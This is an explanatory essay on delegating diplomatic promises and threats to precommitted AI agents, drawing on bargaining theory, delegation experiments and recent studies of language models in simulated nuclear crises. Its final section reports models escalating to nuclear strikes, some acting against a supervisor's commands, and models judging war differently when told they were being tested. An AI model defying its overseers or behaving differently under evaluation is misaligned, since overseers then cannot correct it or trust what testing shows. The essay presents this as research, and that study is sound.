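# Delegating decisions to precommitted AI agents to make states' promises and threats credible

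## Why states struggle to make believable promises and threats

Much of diplomacy consists of promises, such as to leave a border alone or keep a weapon in storage, and threats to answer an attack. No world authority can force governments to keep their word, so the side that hears a promise or threat has to judge whether it will be carried out. One proposed remedy is for a state to give an AI agent authority over some action, fix the agent's policy (the rule that maps what it observes to what it does), let rivals inspect that policy, and give up any easy way of changing it. Such a system is called a precommitted agent, and the state that empowers it is its principal. The proposal rests on a theory of bargaining and war that economists and political scientists have developed since the 1950s.

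In that theory, a commitment is a pledge to do something or to refrain from it. It is credible when the other side believes its maker will keep it. Patell and Guest (2026) use nearly the same definitions in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals about its use of powerful AI. They note that game theorists also require the other side to believe the pledge because keeping it would be rational when the time comes. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting this requirement, since governments benefit from making many pledges that would later be against their interests to keep. A commitment device is an arrangement that removes the option of breaking a pledge or penalises breaking it.

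A promise offers the other side something it wants, such as restraint. A threat warns of harm if the other side misbehaves. Deterrence uses a threat to stop someone from acting, and compellence uses one to make someone act, for instance to withdraw troops already across a border. Many threats need no special backing. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) points out that a country that warns it will fight if attacked is only describing its own incentives. Schelling was more interested in threats that their maker would have no reason to carry out, either before or after the other side misbehaves, such as massive retaliation against small encroachments.

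Whether a threat is believed depends partly on geography. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argued that, roughly speaking, threats to defend the homeland are credible even when unspoken, while threats to fight abroad have to be made credible. He wrote that nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France.

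Nuclear weapons made this problem more acute. A state has a second-strike capability when it could absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still retaliate. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that the balance of terror is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. He compared it to an exchange of all conceivable hostages, because each side leaves its population vulnerable to the other. Whether a government with a second-strike capability would actually retaliate after its cities were destroyed and deterrence had failed depends on its intentions, which a rival cannot observe directly.

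Threats also depend on promises. A government that hunts spies without mercy gives them no reason to come forward unless it also promises immunity to those who do. Schelling concluded that threats and promises are best understood as aspects of one tactic, in which a party binds itself selectively and conditionally. If a state cannot make its promises believable, some of its threats will therefore fail too, because the target expects to suffer whether or not it complies.

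### The commitment problem

War is expensive, so there ought to be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what stops states from reaching one, and he found two main answers. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, along with reasons to misrepresent it. The second is that states face commitment problems, in which they can't reach a deal that both would prefer to war because at least one of them would later have an incentive to break it.

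The arithmetic is easiest to follow in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006). Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 1 unit of value a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that yield. State A would win the war with probability 0.3, so fighting is worth 0.24 a year to A (0.3 × 0.8) and 0.56 a year to State B (0.7 × 0.8). Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.24 and 0.44 a year leaves both better off than a war.

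Now suppose A grows stronger, so that from next year its chance of winning is 0.7. A could then get 0.56 a year by fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves B with at most 0.44 a year from then on. B can still secure 0.56 a year by attacking today. A would like to buy B off, but the most it can hand over now is the whole territory for the first year. If each side values each year at nine tenths of the year before, B's total is 4.96 from accepting and 5.6 from war, so B attacks. A permanent split of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B would have been better for both than war, but A cannot commit to honoring it once it is stronger.

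For patient states, Powell's condition for war is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of victory and d is the share of value that war destroys. The example meets this condition, since 0.32 exceeds 0.2. Peace would have held if A's chance of victory had risen by less than 0.25. The inability to commit therefore becomes dangerous only when a power shift is large and fast relative to what war destroys.

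Neither state in this story misunderstands the other or wants war for its own sake. Fearon stresses that B, the declining state, can have reason to attack even if it expects no future attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger. He adds that if B could commit itself to fight next year rather than give in to A's larger demands, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would have no need to attack now. Either a believable promise from A or a believable threat from B would keep the peace, but neither state can make one.

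The same problem arises even without long-run growth in either state's power. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. States are in this position when whoever attacks first gains a large advantage. Powell shows that the mechanism is the one already described, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power. He finds the same mechanism in disputes over places such as the Golan Heights, where making a concession now leaves a state weaker in the next round.

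It is less certain how often wars start this way. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but Fearon doubts that the pure gunslinger case has happened often. He notes that even in July 1914, European leaders did not think that one side would always want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other causes of war worse. Powell does not dismiss private information as a cause of war, but he argues that it explains long wars poorly, because after a few years of fighting each side knows fairly well what the other can do. The cause matters for any commitment device, because making a promise binding helps when a state fears the promise will not be kept, but does much less for a state that has misjudged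 how hard its rival will fight.

### Chicken, and the driver who cannot turn

The game of chicken is the standard illustration for threats. Two drivers, A and B, head straight at each other, and each must choose to yield or stand firm. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A stands firm | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

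If both drivers yield, nothing happens. If one yields, that driver loses a little face and the other gains a little. If neither yields, they crash. Both yielding is not stable, since either driver could gain 1 by standing firm instead. There are two stable outcomes in which one driver yields and the other stands firm, but the payoffs in the table don't determine which driver yields.

In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise in the same way, each standing firm just often enough to leave the other indifferent between standing firm and yielding. If B stands firm with probability p, A's expected payoff is −p from yielding and (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p, from standing firm. These are equal when p is 0.1, so each driver stands firm 10% of the time, they collide 1% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1. That is worse than the 0 they would each get if both could be relied on to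 yield. Drivers stand firm more often when a collision is less severe. If its payoff were −2 instead of −10, each would stand firm half the time and they would collide in a quarter of rounds.

Now suppose B can see that A cannot yield. In a post on AI systems and bargaining, Leskelä gives the example of a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver. In Schelling's essay, the driver speeds up until he can no longer stop. B must then choose between yielding (−1) and crashing (−10), so B yields and A gets +1. Schelling borrowed a legal phrase to describe this situation, in which A has left B the "last clear chance" to avoid the accident.

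Disabling its steering helps A only if B knows about it. If A does so in secret, B still stands firm one time in ten, so A's expected payoff stays at −0.1, while the chance of a crash rises from 1% to 10% and B's expected payoff falls to −1.9. B need not be certain that A is committed, though. With these payoffs, B does better to yield whenever it thinks the chance that A will stand firm is above one in ten, which is one reason a threat of catastrophe can work even when the target half suspects a bluff. A also has little room for error. Once it has committed itself, it does better than in the random equilibrium only if B yields more than nine times in ten. B might fail to yield because it is inattentive, doesn't believe A, or has disabled its own steering.

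A deterrent threat has to be conditional, which the game of Chicken leaves out. The driver in Chicken commits to a single course whatever happens, which is much like moving first. In the small games that close his essay, Schelling shows that committing to one fixed move is not enough to deter. The threatener has to commit to a rule that sets one response if the other side attacks and another if it does not.

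### The power to bind oneself

Schelling concluded from cases like these that in bargaining, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Strength, wealth and skill can even be handicaps, because an opponent knows that a capable party is able to give way. In one of his examples, a buyer is willing to pay $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, so paying more no longer makes sense for him. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

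A second method is to give up control by bargaining through an agent. Schelling explained that this can strengthen a commitment in two ways. The principal can give the agent instructions that are visibly hard or impossible to change. A purchasing agent cannot offer more than $16,000 if that is all the board has authorised and the directors cannot meet again for several months. Alternatively, the principal can choose an agent whose incentives differ from its own. A private motorist's threat to sue over a dented car is not very convincing, but an insurance company has more reason to go through with it because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

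An executive that negotiates under a law its legislature cannot amend in time can truthfully say that its hands are tied. Leaders also stake their reputations in public, so that backing down would harm them at home or abroad (political scientists call this harm audience costs). *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), a critique of Schelling's bargaining theory, argues that his work typifies an American habit of relying on technical fixes and military force instead of political insight and diplomacy. That warning is fair when a dispute is about what the two sides want. It applies less to Fearon's preventive war, where both governments understand each other perfectly well and still cannot rely on a deal.

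### Why people make poor locks

Schelling noted that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most of the available ways are ambiguous or work only occasionally. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he judged that the United States could not find, or could not bring itself to trust, a persuasive way to commit itself to massive retaliation against certain kinds of aggression.

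One weakness is that people can be persuaded to back down. Once a threat has failed to deter, carrying it out benefits neither side, so both have an interest in avoiding it. The target can foresee this, which makes the threat less believable. Schelling warned that any vagueness in the terms becomes a loophole, so a credible threat should leave as little room as possible for judgment when the time comes to carry it out. Even the house buyer's bet can be undone, since the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to cancel it. An opponent may also argue, sometimes successfully, that the commitment never covered the case at hand.

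Even a sincere pledge may also be broken later because the officials who made it leave or change their aims, so a rival that trusts today's government still has to wonder about the next one. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They pair it with a power shift problem that follows Powell's logic. A penalty large enough to hold a government to its word now may look trivial to the same government once it is much stronger.

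A state can also try to bind itself by giving an agent limited authority, but this works only while the state cannot reach the agent or cannot change its instructions. The board in Schelling's example had months between meetings, and his messenger was too far away for a second message to arrive in time. A modern government can telephone its negotiator or its general within minutes, and its rivals know this. The general may disobey a new order, but a state that counts on this cannot rely on its general to follow orders.

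Some locks work as commitments because no one on the spot can be persuaded to open them. Schelling listed a few in a footnote, including time locks on bank vaults and trucks with signs warning that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, which leaves a robber no reason to threaten him. But each of these devices does a single simple thing, and the pledges that states most need to make are conditional and hard to spell out. Cold War strategists imagined a far more drastic device, the doomsday machine, which would retaliate with no human decision. An AI agent would lie somewhere between, able to follow a complicated rule without a person to pressure. It might also be harder to judge than a person. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that AI systems would automatically be more credible than humans, since people share an evolutionary history and are adapted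 to judging one another, while a trained system may be opaque even to other machines.

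## What makes an AI agent a commitment device

A government can give an AI system a great deal of authority without binding itself. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a game theory paper, treats an agent with an irreversible instruction as a device that commits the player who sends it. Irreversibility is an assumption in a mathematical model, but a government has to make the instruction irreversible and then convince its rival that it is.

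### Conditions for a binding agent

Suppose a government promises never to attack a rival's power grid, and puts its cyber weapons under the control of an AI agent whose policy is to refuse any order to use them on a grid. Whether this binds the government depends on five conditions. The agent's decision has to be final, with no minister's approval needed. Its policy has to be fixed, so that it would still refuse next year any order it refuses today. The government must have no way to secretly override or replace the agent. No other system can be able to carry out the attacks the agent refuses, since a spare set of cyber weapons in another ministry would make the refusal pointless. Finally, the rival has to be able to see that the other four conditions hold.

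Threats need the same conditions, with one change. If the agent's policy is to cut off gas exports when a rival's troops cross a border, no second system should be able to turn the gas back on.

The override condition includes the word "quiet" because a government can nearly always dismantle its own machine given enough time. If dismantling takes three months and the rival would notice on the first day, the promise still holds for about three months, which may be long enough for the rival to prepare.

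Most of these conditions concern the world around the agent, which is the hardest part to inspect. A rival could read all of the agent's code and learn nothing about spare weapons held by another ministry. Leskelä raises a similar worry about AI systems that rebuild themselves to be easy to inspect. Such a system could have changed something important in its environment beforehand, and ruling this out would take a lot of effort.

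The conditions are easier to meet when the outcome is digital. A program on a blockchain can hold the money it is set to pay out, but no program can hold an army or a pipeline that way. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Crapis and colleagues) discusses cryptographic commitment devices that already coordinate algorithmic agents with millions to billions of dollars at stake, although it uses these cases mainly to illustrate security problems.

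Several older arrangements look similar but lack at least one of the conditions. In decision support, an AI system recommends an action and an official decides. Even if the official has accepted every recommendation for years, a rival can still try to persuade or frighten them when the decision comes. Officers with delegated authority, such as a submarine captain who may fire without further orders, do control the outcome, but nobody can inspect a captain's policy, and the captain may not know what they will do until they have to decide.

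A tripwire force is a small number of troops stationed where an invader would have to kill some of them. Their deaths would make it harder for their government to stay out of the war, and its leaders would be more likely to want to fight, but they would still make the decision. A precommitted agent acts regardless of what the leaders want.

A neutral enforcer is a third party that holds states to their agreements. Leskelä considers an AI version, a very capable system that several AI systems would build together to check one another's commitments or punish those who broke them. States would have to agree on who builds it and give it deep access to their affairs. A precommitted agent belongs to one state and needs no other state's consent, so it is easier to set up, but the rival has more reason to suspect it.

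### A secret off-switch and an agent that keeps learning

Suppose the government in the example has built a secret off-switch into its agent. As long as the rival does not know about the switch, the government gets the same diplomatic benefit as it would from a binding agent. The agent is still a bluff under the conditions above, because the government can quietly override it. A government might want the switch for a good reason, such as stopping an agent that misfires, but the rival cannot tell whether the reason is good.

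A rival can rarely rule out a hidden switch, so it will discount every agent it inspects, including those of honest governments. How much doubt a commitment can withstand depends on the stakes. In the game of chicken, a chance of just over one in ten that the other driver would stand firm was enough for the commitment to work. A rival deciding whether to lower its defences because of a promise will probably want to be much surer.

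An agent that keeps learning after activation is a less obvious case. Its policy is still fixed in the sense that its learning procedure is a rule that maps everything it has observed to its next action. But to predict the agent, the rival would have to know everything it will learn from. The government could also change the agent's behaviour by choosing what it learns from, which amounts to covertly overriding it. A learning agent is therefore not precommitted unless the rival can also see and constrain what it learns.

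Freezing the agent's parameters closes this loophole but leaves a smaller one. A government that controls the agent's sensors could still change its behavior by feeding it false evidence, for instance that the target is a military server and not a power grid. An inspection therefore has to cover the agent's sources of information as well as its code. A frozen policy doesn't have to be simple, so the agent can still follow the conditional rules that deterrence needs.

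### The argument for delegation

The case for using such an agent has five premises:

1. The state gains from being believed when it makes the promise or threat.
2. The means it already has, such as its reputation, treaties and public pledges, do not make it believable enough.
3. An AI agent can hold a fixed policy.
4. The rival can see that the agent holds it and that the state has no way around it.
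5. The policy acts well in the cases that actually arise.

If all five premises are true, the state does better by delegating. Premise 1 is false when the rival would act the same way even if it believed the state, as when war comes from misjudged strength rather than distrust. Premise 2 is about how the agent compares with the alternatives, and a state whose word is already trusted would take on the agent's risks for little gain. Whether AI systems can hold to a fixed policy is a technical question, and the answer may change from year to year.

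Premises 4 and 5 are in tension. Leskelä notes that automatic mechanisms can be credible when they are simple enough for outsiders to see how they work. But mechanisms that simple probably could not represent the most interesting agreements, and they adapt badly to unforeseen events. A more elaborate policy would handle more situations sensibly but would be harder for a rival to check.

Economists have studied the premise about visibility most closely. In their work on strategic delegation, they examine when someone gains by hiring an agent to play a game for them, and what happens if the other side cannot see the agent's instructions.

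### Visible and hidden instructions

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) works through a small bargaining game. A proposer can make a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses those amounts. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept the low offer, since $1 is better than nothing, and the proposer knows this.

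Now the responder hires a delegate whose contract pays only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one. If the proposer can see the contract, it makes the high offer, and the responder earns $5 minus the delegate's cost. Hiring the delegate is worthwhile if it costs less than $4. The delegate works as a precommitted threat because it would reject a low offer even though this hurts the responder. The proposer has no use for a delegate, since it can already expect $5 without one, the most the game offers.

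*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves a much broader result about games in which players act through agents and the contracts are common knowledge, so that everyone knows them and knows that the others do. Any Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game, meaning one where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with agents. This is the only equilibrium in which no player relies on a threat or promise that it would later abandon. The paper demonstrates the result with two competing firms. In principle, then, two states could use visible delegation to get out of a situation that is bad for both. But the theorem also covers lopsided outcomes, because a division that gives one side nearly everything can be Pareto-optimal.

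Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether contracts can still work as commitments when the other side cannot see them. He concluded that, in terms of Nash equilibrium outcomes, they cannot if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. A rival that cannot see the instructions will expect the ones the principal would most like to give, which are to do what the principal would have done in person. The rival therefore treats the delegate as if it were the principal.

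Katz thought that his two assumptions would usually fail in practice. When they fail, contract terms meant to motivate an agent or share risk with it may also commit the agent as a side effect. For example, a salesperson on commission bargains differently from the shop's owner, and customers can guess why. An AI agent that does not care about income or effort probably provides less of this accidental commitment, so a state that uses one has to rely more on showing the agent's instructions.

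Koçkesen and Ok found a partial way around Katz's result. A rival that cannot read a contract may still notice that it is dealing with a delegate. In the bargaining game, suppose the responder can hire a delegate on either the tough contract or a weak one that pays for accepting any offer. The proposer sees the delegate but not the contract, and will try a low offer if it thinks there is more than a one in five chance that the contract is weak. But the responder gains nothing by paying someone to accept what it would have accepted anyway. A proposer who realizes this will conclude that the contract is tough and make the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok extend this argument to a wide class of two-player games and find that the principal will delegate if the cost is low enough.

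This argument assumes that the principal has no other reason to hire a delegate. Governments adopt AI systems because they are fast or cheap, or because other governments have them, so a rival can infer much less about an agent's instructions from its presence alone. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that principal and delegate cannot renegotiate once the game begins, which is another form of the condition that a state cannot quietly override its agent.

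### When inspection makes mistakes

Real inspections reveal some information, but not everything. Suppose a state can either restrain itself or exploit its rival, and the rival can either trust the state or guard against it. Each cell lists the state's payoff first and the rival's second.

| | Rival trusts | Rival guards |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| State exploits | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

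Exploiting is better for the state whatever the rival does. The rival expects this and guards, so the state gets 2 and the rival gets 1. If the state could install an agent that kept it from exploiting the rival, and the rival could see this perfectly, the rival would trust the state and each would get 3.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight error in observation eliminates the advantage of committing first. Suppose the rival is certain that the state has installed the restrained agent. The rival will then attribute any bad reading to inspection error and trust the state anyway. But a state that expects this can install an exploiting agent instead and collect 4, so the rival's certainty cannot last, however small the inspection error. If neither side randomises (pure strategies), the only equilibrium is the one without commitment, in which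 the state exploits and the rival guards.

This reasoning applies only to a commitment that the state would prefer to break. A driver in chicken who stands firm against a yielding opponent does not want to swerve, so a little noise does not undo that commitment. When a deterrent threat works, the state never has to carry it out, so it gains nothing by secretly leaving the retaliating agent uninstalled, unless the agent is expensive or might misfire. In that case, the state would prefer to install a convincing dummy, and Bagwell's problem returns.

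In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players randomise. They showed that when the noise is small, his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome.

The game above also has such an equilibrium. Suppose the inspection gives the wrong reading 10% of the time, whichever agent the state has installed. In this equilibrium, the state installs the restrained agent 90% of the time and an exploiting agent otherwise. The rival always trusts the state after a good reading. After a bad reading, the agent is equally likely to be a restrained one with a wrong reading (0.9 × 0.1) or an exploiting one with a correct reading (0.1 × 0.9). The rival then expects a payoff of 1.5 whether it trusts or guards, so it is willing to do either, and it guards after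 62.5% of bad readings.

That percentage keeps the state from always cheating, because restrained and exploiting agents give it the same expected payoff. A restrained agent meets a guarded rival 6.25% of the time, which gives the state 3 − 2 × 0.0625 = 2.875. An exploiting agent meets a guarded rival 56.25% of the time, which gives 4 − 2 × 0.5625 = 2.875. If the state could not commit at all, it would expect 2 instead of 2.875, and the rival would expect 1 instead of 2.7. The state still exploits a rival that trusted it in about 4% of cases.

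With an error rate of e, the state's payoff in this equilibrium is 3 − e/(1 − 2e), which is about 2.99 when inspections are wrong 1% of the time and 2.5 when they are wrong 25% of the time. At 25%, the rival already guards after every bad reading, so if inspections are any less accurate, it cannot make cheating unattractive. The equilibrium then disappears and the state's payoff falls back to 2.

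With the same numbers, commitment is worth 0.875 to the state at a 10% error rate. If a serious mistake by the agent would lower the state's payoff by 50 on the same scale, delegation stops being worthwhile once the chance of such a mistake exceeds 1.75%.

The game also has other equilibria, which is a harder problem for van Damme and Hurkens. In one, the state installs the restrained agent only 10% of the time, and the rival guards after every bad reading and 37.5% of good ones. The state's expected payoff is then only 2.125. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of how players settle on an equilibrium and found that the combination selects the favourable one. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows more generally that, except in games with unusual coincidences among the payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome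 of the noiseless game has a close counterpart when the noise is small. That outcome may not be the one the committing state hoped for.

Inspection also costs money, and a rival that feels sure of what it would find has no reason to pay. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard economic games, even a small inspection cost gives players the same payoffs they would get if the first mover's action were invisible. Allowing for players who are not fully rational restores the value of commitment. By contrast, *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that a mixed equilibrium fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the second mover can pay for a more precise signal.

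The result in the table also holds with a small inspection fee. The state restrains itself slightly less than 90% of the time, the rival inspects 62.5% of the time and guards whenever the reading is bad, and the state still expects a payoff of 2.875. The rival keeps inspecting only because it is not certain that the state will restrain itself.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the dispute in a laboratory in Berlin. Their game was almost the same as this one. The first mover's earnings, in German marks, were 1.6 times the state's payoffs in the table, and the mixed equilibria have the same probabilities. The second mover's earnings differed in that they were highest when nobody committed. The 120 economics students were split evenly among three versions, in which the signal about the first mover's choice was wrong 0%, 1% or 10% of the time. They played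 five rounds, each against a new opponent. In the noisy versions, students drew numbered chips from an urn to decide whether the signal would be true.

In the first round, 15 of 20 first movers committed when the signal was perfect, 13 when it was wrong 1% of the time and 7 when it was wrong 10% of the time. By the fifth round, the numbers were 14, 19 and 14. In another session, 22 students played ten rounds with a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. Three of the 11 first movers committed in the first round, and 9 did in each of the last three. Second movers mostly trusted the signal. When it indicated a commitment, they responded as if there were none in only 16 of 212 cases.

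Huck and Müller's data support their conclusion that experienced players do not behave as Bagwell predicted. For states, however, the first round may be the better guide, because a government may install a precommitted agent only once, against a rival it knows well and without practice rounds. In that round, noise of 10% cut commitments by about half.

### Laboratory tests of delegates

Other experiments examine delegation itself. Face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory but seems to break down often in the real world. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, suggested that this is because real bargaining usually takes place between agents. When they had agents bargain in place of principals, inefficiency rose substantially. This suggests that a state whose agent holds firm may win better terms in some disputes but lose the deal in others.

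*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) used an ultimatum game, the kind of take-it-or-leave-it bargaining that Koçkesen and Ok analysed. Proposers who used a delegate received a larger share, whether delegation was compulsory or optional. Commitment cannot explain this, because the proposers did not use their delegates to commit themselves.

Responders who used a delegate without showing its instructions received a smaller share. Proposers thought the delegate would be more willing than its principal to accept a tough offer. Koçkesen and Ok expect the opposite from a proposer who thinks carefully about why anyone would hire a delegate. A state that keeps its agent's policy secret could therefore end up worse off than with no agent, because rivals may assume the agent will give in easily.

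Principals do not always use delegation as theory recommends. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms chose whether to pay their managers for profit alone or to add a sales bonus. Theory predicts that owners will choose the bonus, since a manager who cares about sales is committed to producing more, but they rarely did. Their choice was sensible because a commitment is only worth making if the other side responds as expected, and when the two managers had different contracts, they did not play as the theory assumed.

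*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) studied a social dilemma, a situation in which individual and collective interests conflict. Participants cooperated more when they programmed autonomous vehicles to act for them than when they drove themselves. The study had 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies press release *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Four earlier studies, reported in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), found that people also made fairer decisions in ultimatum and negotiation tasks when they acted through a programmed representative.

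If leaders behave like these participants, an agent whose policy they set in advance might be more restrained than they would be in a crisis. But generalizing from a computer task to weapons policy is a large step, and the findings concern what people choose to program, so they do not show that the other side would believe the agent will follow its policy.

The limited evidence on belief is less encouraging. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups had to contribute enough to a common effort to avoid a shared loss. Cooperation and group success rose when participants delegated their choices to artificial agents, but participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that earlier studies consistently found people cooperate less with machines than with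 other people. In that paper, agents built on large language models closed the gap when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically.

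## Whether current AI systems can hold a fixed policy

The third premise, that an AI agent can hold a fixed policy, would be easy to accept if the agent were as simple as a time lock. But the conditional pledges that states most need require some understanding of the situation. The machines that come closest to such understanding learn their policies from data, so nobody writes those policies out in advance.

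### Hard-coded rules and trained models

The government that promises never to attack a rival's power grid could have its engineers write the promise as a short program that checks each proposed target against a list of the grid's network addresses and blocks any match. The rival's engineers could read the program and know what it would do with any address. But the program would follow the list even when the result made no sense. If a grid operator moved its control software to a rented data centre that was not on the list, the program would allow an attack on that software.

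A trained model, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, could read a description of the data centre and recognise it as part of the grid. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on agents that would refuse to breach a treaty, notes that earlier scholars doubted that anyone could program a nuanced legal code by hand, and argues that learned systems are a reason to revisit the question. Such a system's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights imply a policy but contain no written rule such as "never attack a grid", so the practical way to find out what the model will do in a given case is to run it on that case or a similar one.

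In a narrow sense, a trained model can be as fixed as the program. If its operators freeze the weights and turn off the random sampling that normally varies its answers, the same input will give almost exactly the same output each time. But the rival also needs the model to refuse every attack on a grid, whoever gives the order and however they describe the target. Most of the evidence on language models concerns this harder requirement.

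### Training a model to refuse

Developers usually start with a document that describes in ordinary language how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models or OpenAI's Model Spec. They use it to choose training examples and to decide which outputs to reward. Training adjusts the weights until the model's behaviour roughly fits the document, but the model does not execute the document like code.

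Operators can also give the model the text each time it runs. In one design sketched in *Treaty-Following AI*, the agent writes out its reasoning before it acts, looks for treaty provisions that the action might breach, and refuses if the risk of a breach is too high. An inspector can read this reasoning, but it may not show how the model reached its answer. The article describes experiments in which the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law. The models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule, but instead of following it they had searched the literature in general and relied on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profits.

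Trained refusals are also weak because anyone who holds a model's weights can keep training it. A short round of extra training can remove a model's refusals while leaving most of its skills intact, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Companies that sell access to chatbots reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers. A state's precommitted agent would normally run on the state's own computers, so the one party with a motive to remove the refusal would hold the weights. A government could also train the agent not to carry out a retaliation that the government no longer wanted.

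A government that holds its agent's weights can quietly override the agent by retraining it, unless something outside the model prevents this. If a company holds the weights instead, the pledge depends on the company, which can usually update the model whenever it likes.

### The same model in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with their weights unaltered, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from a ladder of options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options, giving 125 to the start of nuclear signalling, 450 to the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 to all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

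GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline than in games without one. Without a deadline, the median of its highest moves was 175, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games. With a deadline, the median was 900, and it used them in every game. Payne suspects that its training set a high threshold for escalation which the pressure of a deadline could overcome, though he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. He also notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from the rest of the story, and only nine games had no deadline. Still, a rival that had watched GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have badly underestimated how far it would escalate under one.

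None of the three models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. A state that wanted its agent to make concessions under agreed conditions could not assume that an off-the-shelf model would do so.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested, including GPT-4, escalated early in simulated conflicts. It also cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of 12 later models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's strategic moves and found that even models aware of the risks could be drawn into a spiral, though he calls this evidence anecdotal.

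Payne's games don't show whether a model would make the same choice in the same situation again. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied which country was deciding and how the prompt framed the situation, and gave every prompt to eight models five times. In the scenarios about escalation, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. All five answers matched on only 43% of these prompts overall, with individual models ranging from 25% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 72% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview). On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

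Some of this variation comes from the design, since the researchers left random sampling on and shuffled the order of the options. But turning sampling off would not solve the problem. A model whose answers to a prompt split three to two would then give the same answer every time, but a slight rewording of the prompt might change that answer.

Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. A state might prefer such a model for making a threat believable, but would not for promising restraint.

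Details that should not matter, such as the language of the prompt, can greatly change a model's decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision at the end of an invented crisis. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so Touchent presented the crisis as a board game in which the model advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. In one version, the country was certain to win without a nuclear strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched one anyway in 12 of 30 runs with an English prompt, and in none of 30 with a Japanese prompt.

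Touchent then told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, the model launched in 40% of runs without this instruction, 93% when told to reason in English, and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Four other models launched in at least 83% of runs in every scenario and language, so their policy was much easier to predict, though few governments would want a policy of launching so often.

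A model can also behave differently when it is being inspected. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He used 32 combinations of factors such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and ran each one ten times. He then repeated the exercise with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model.

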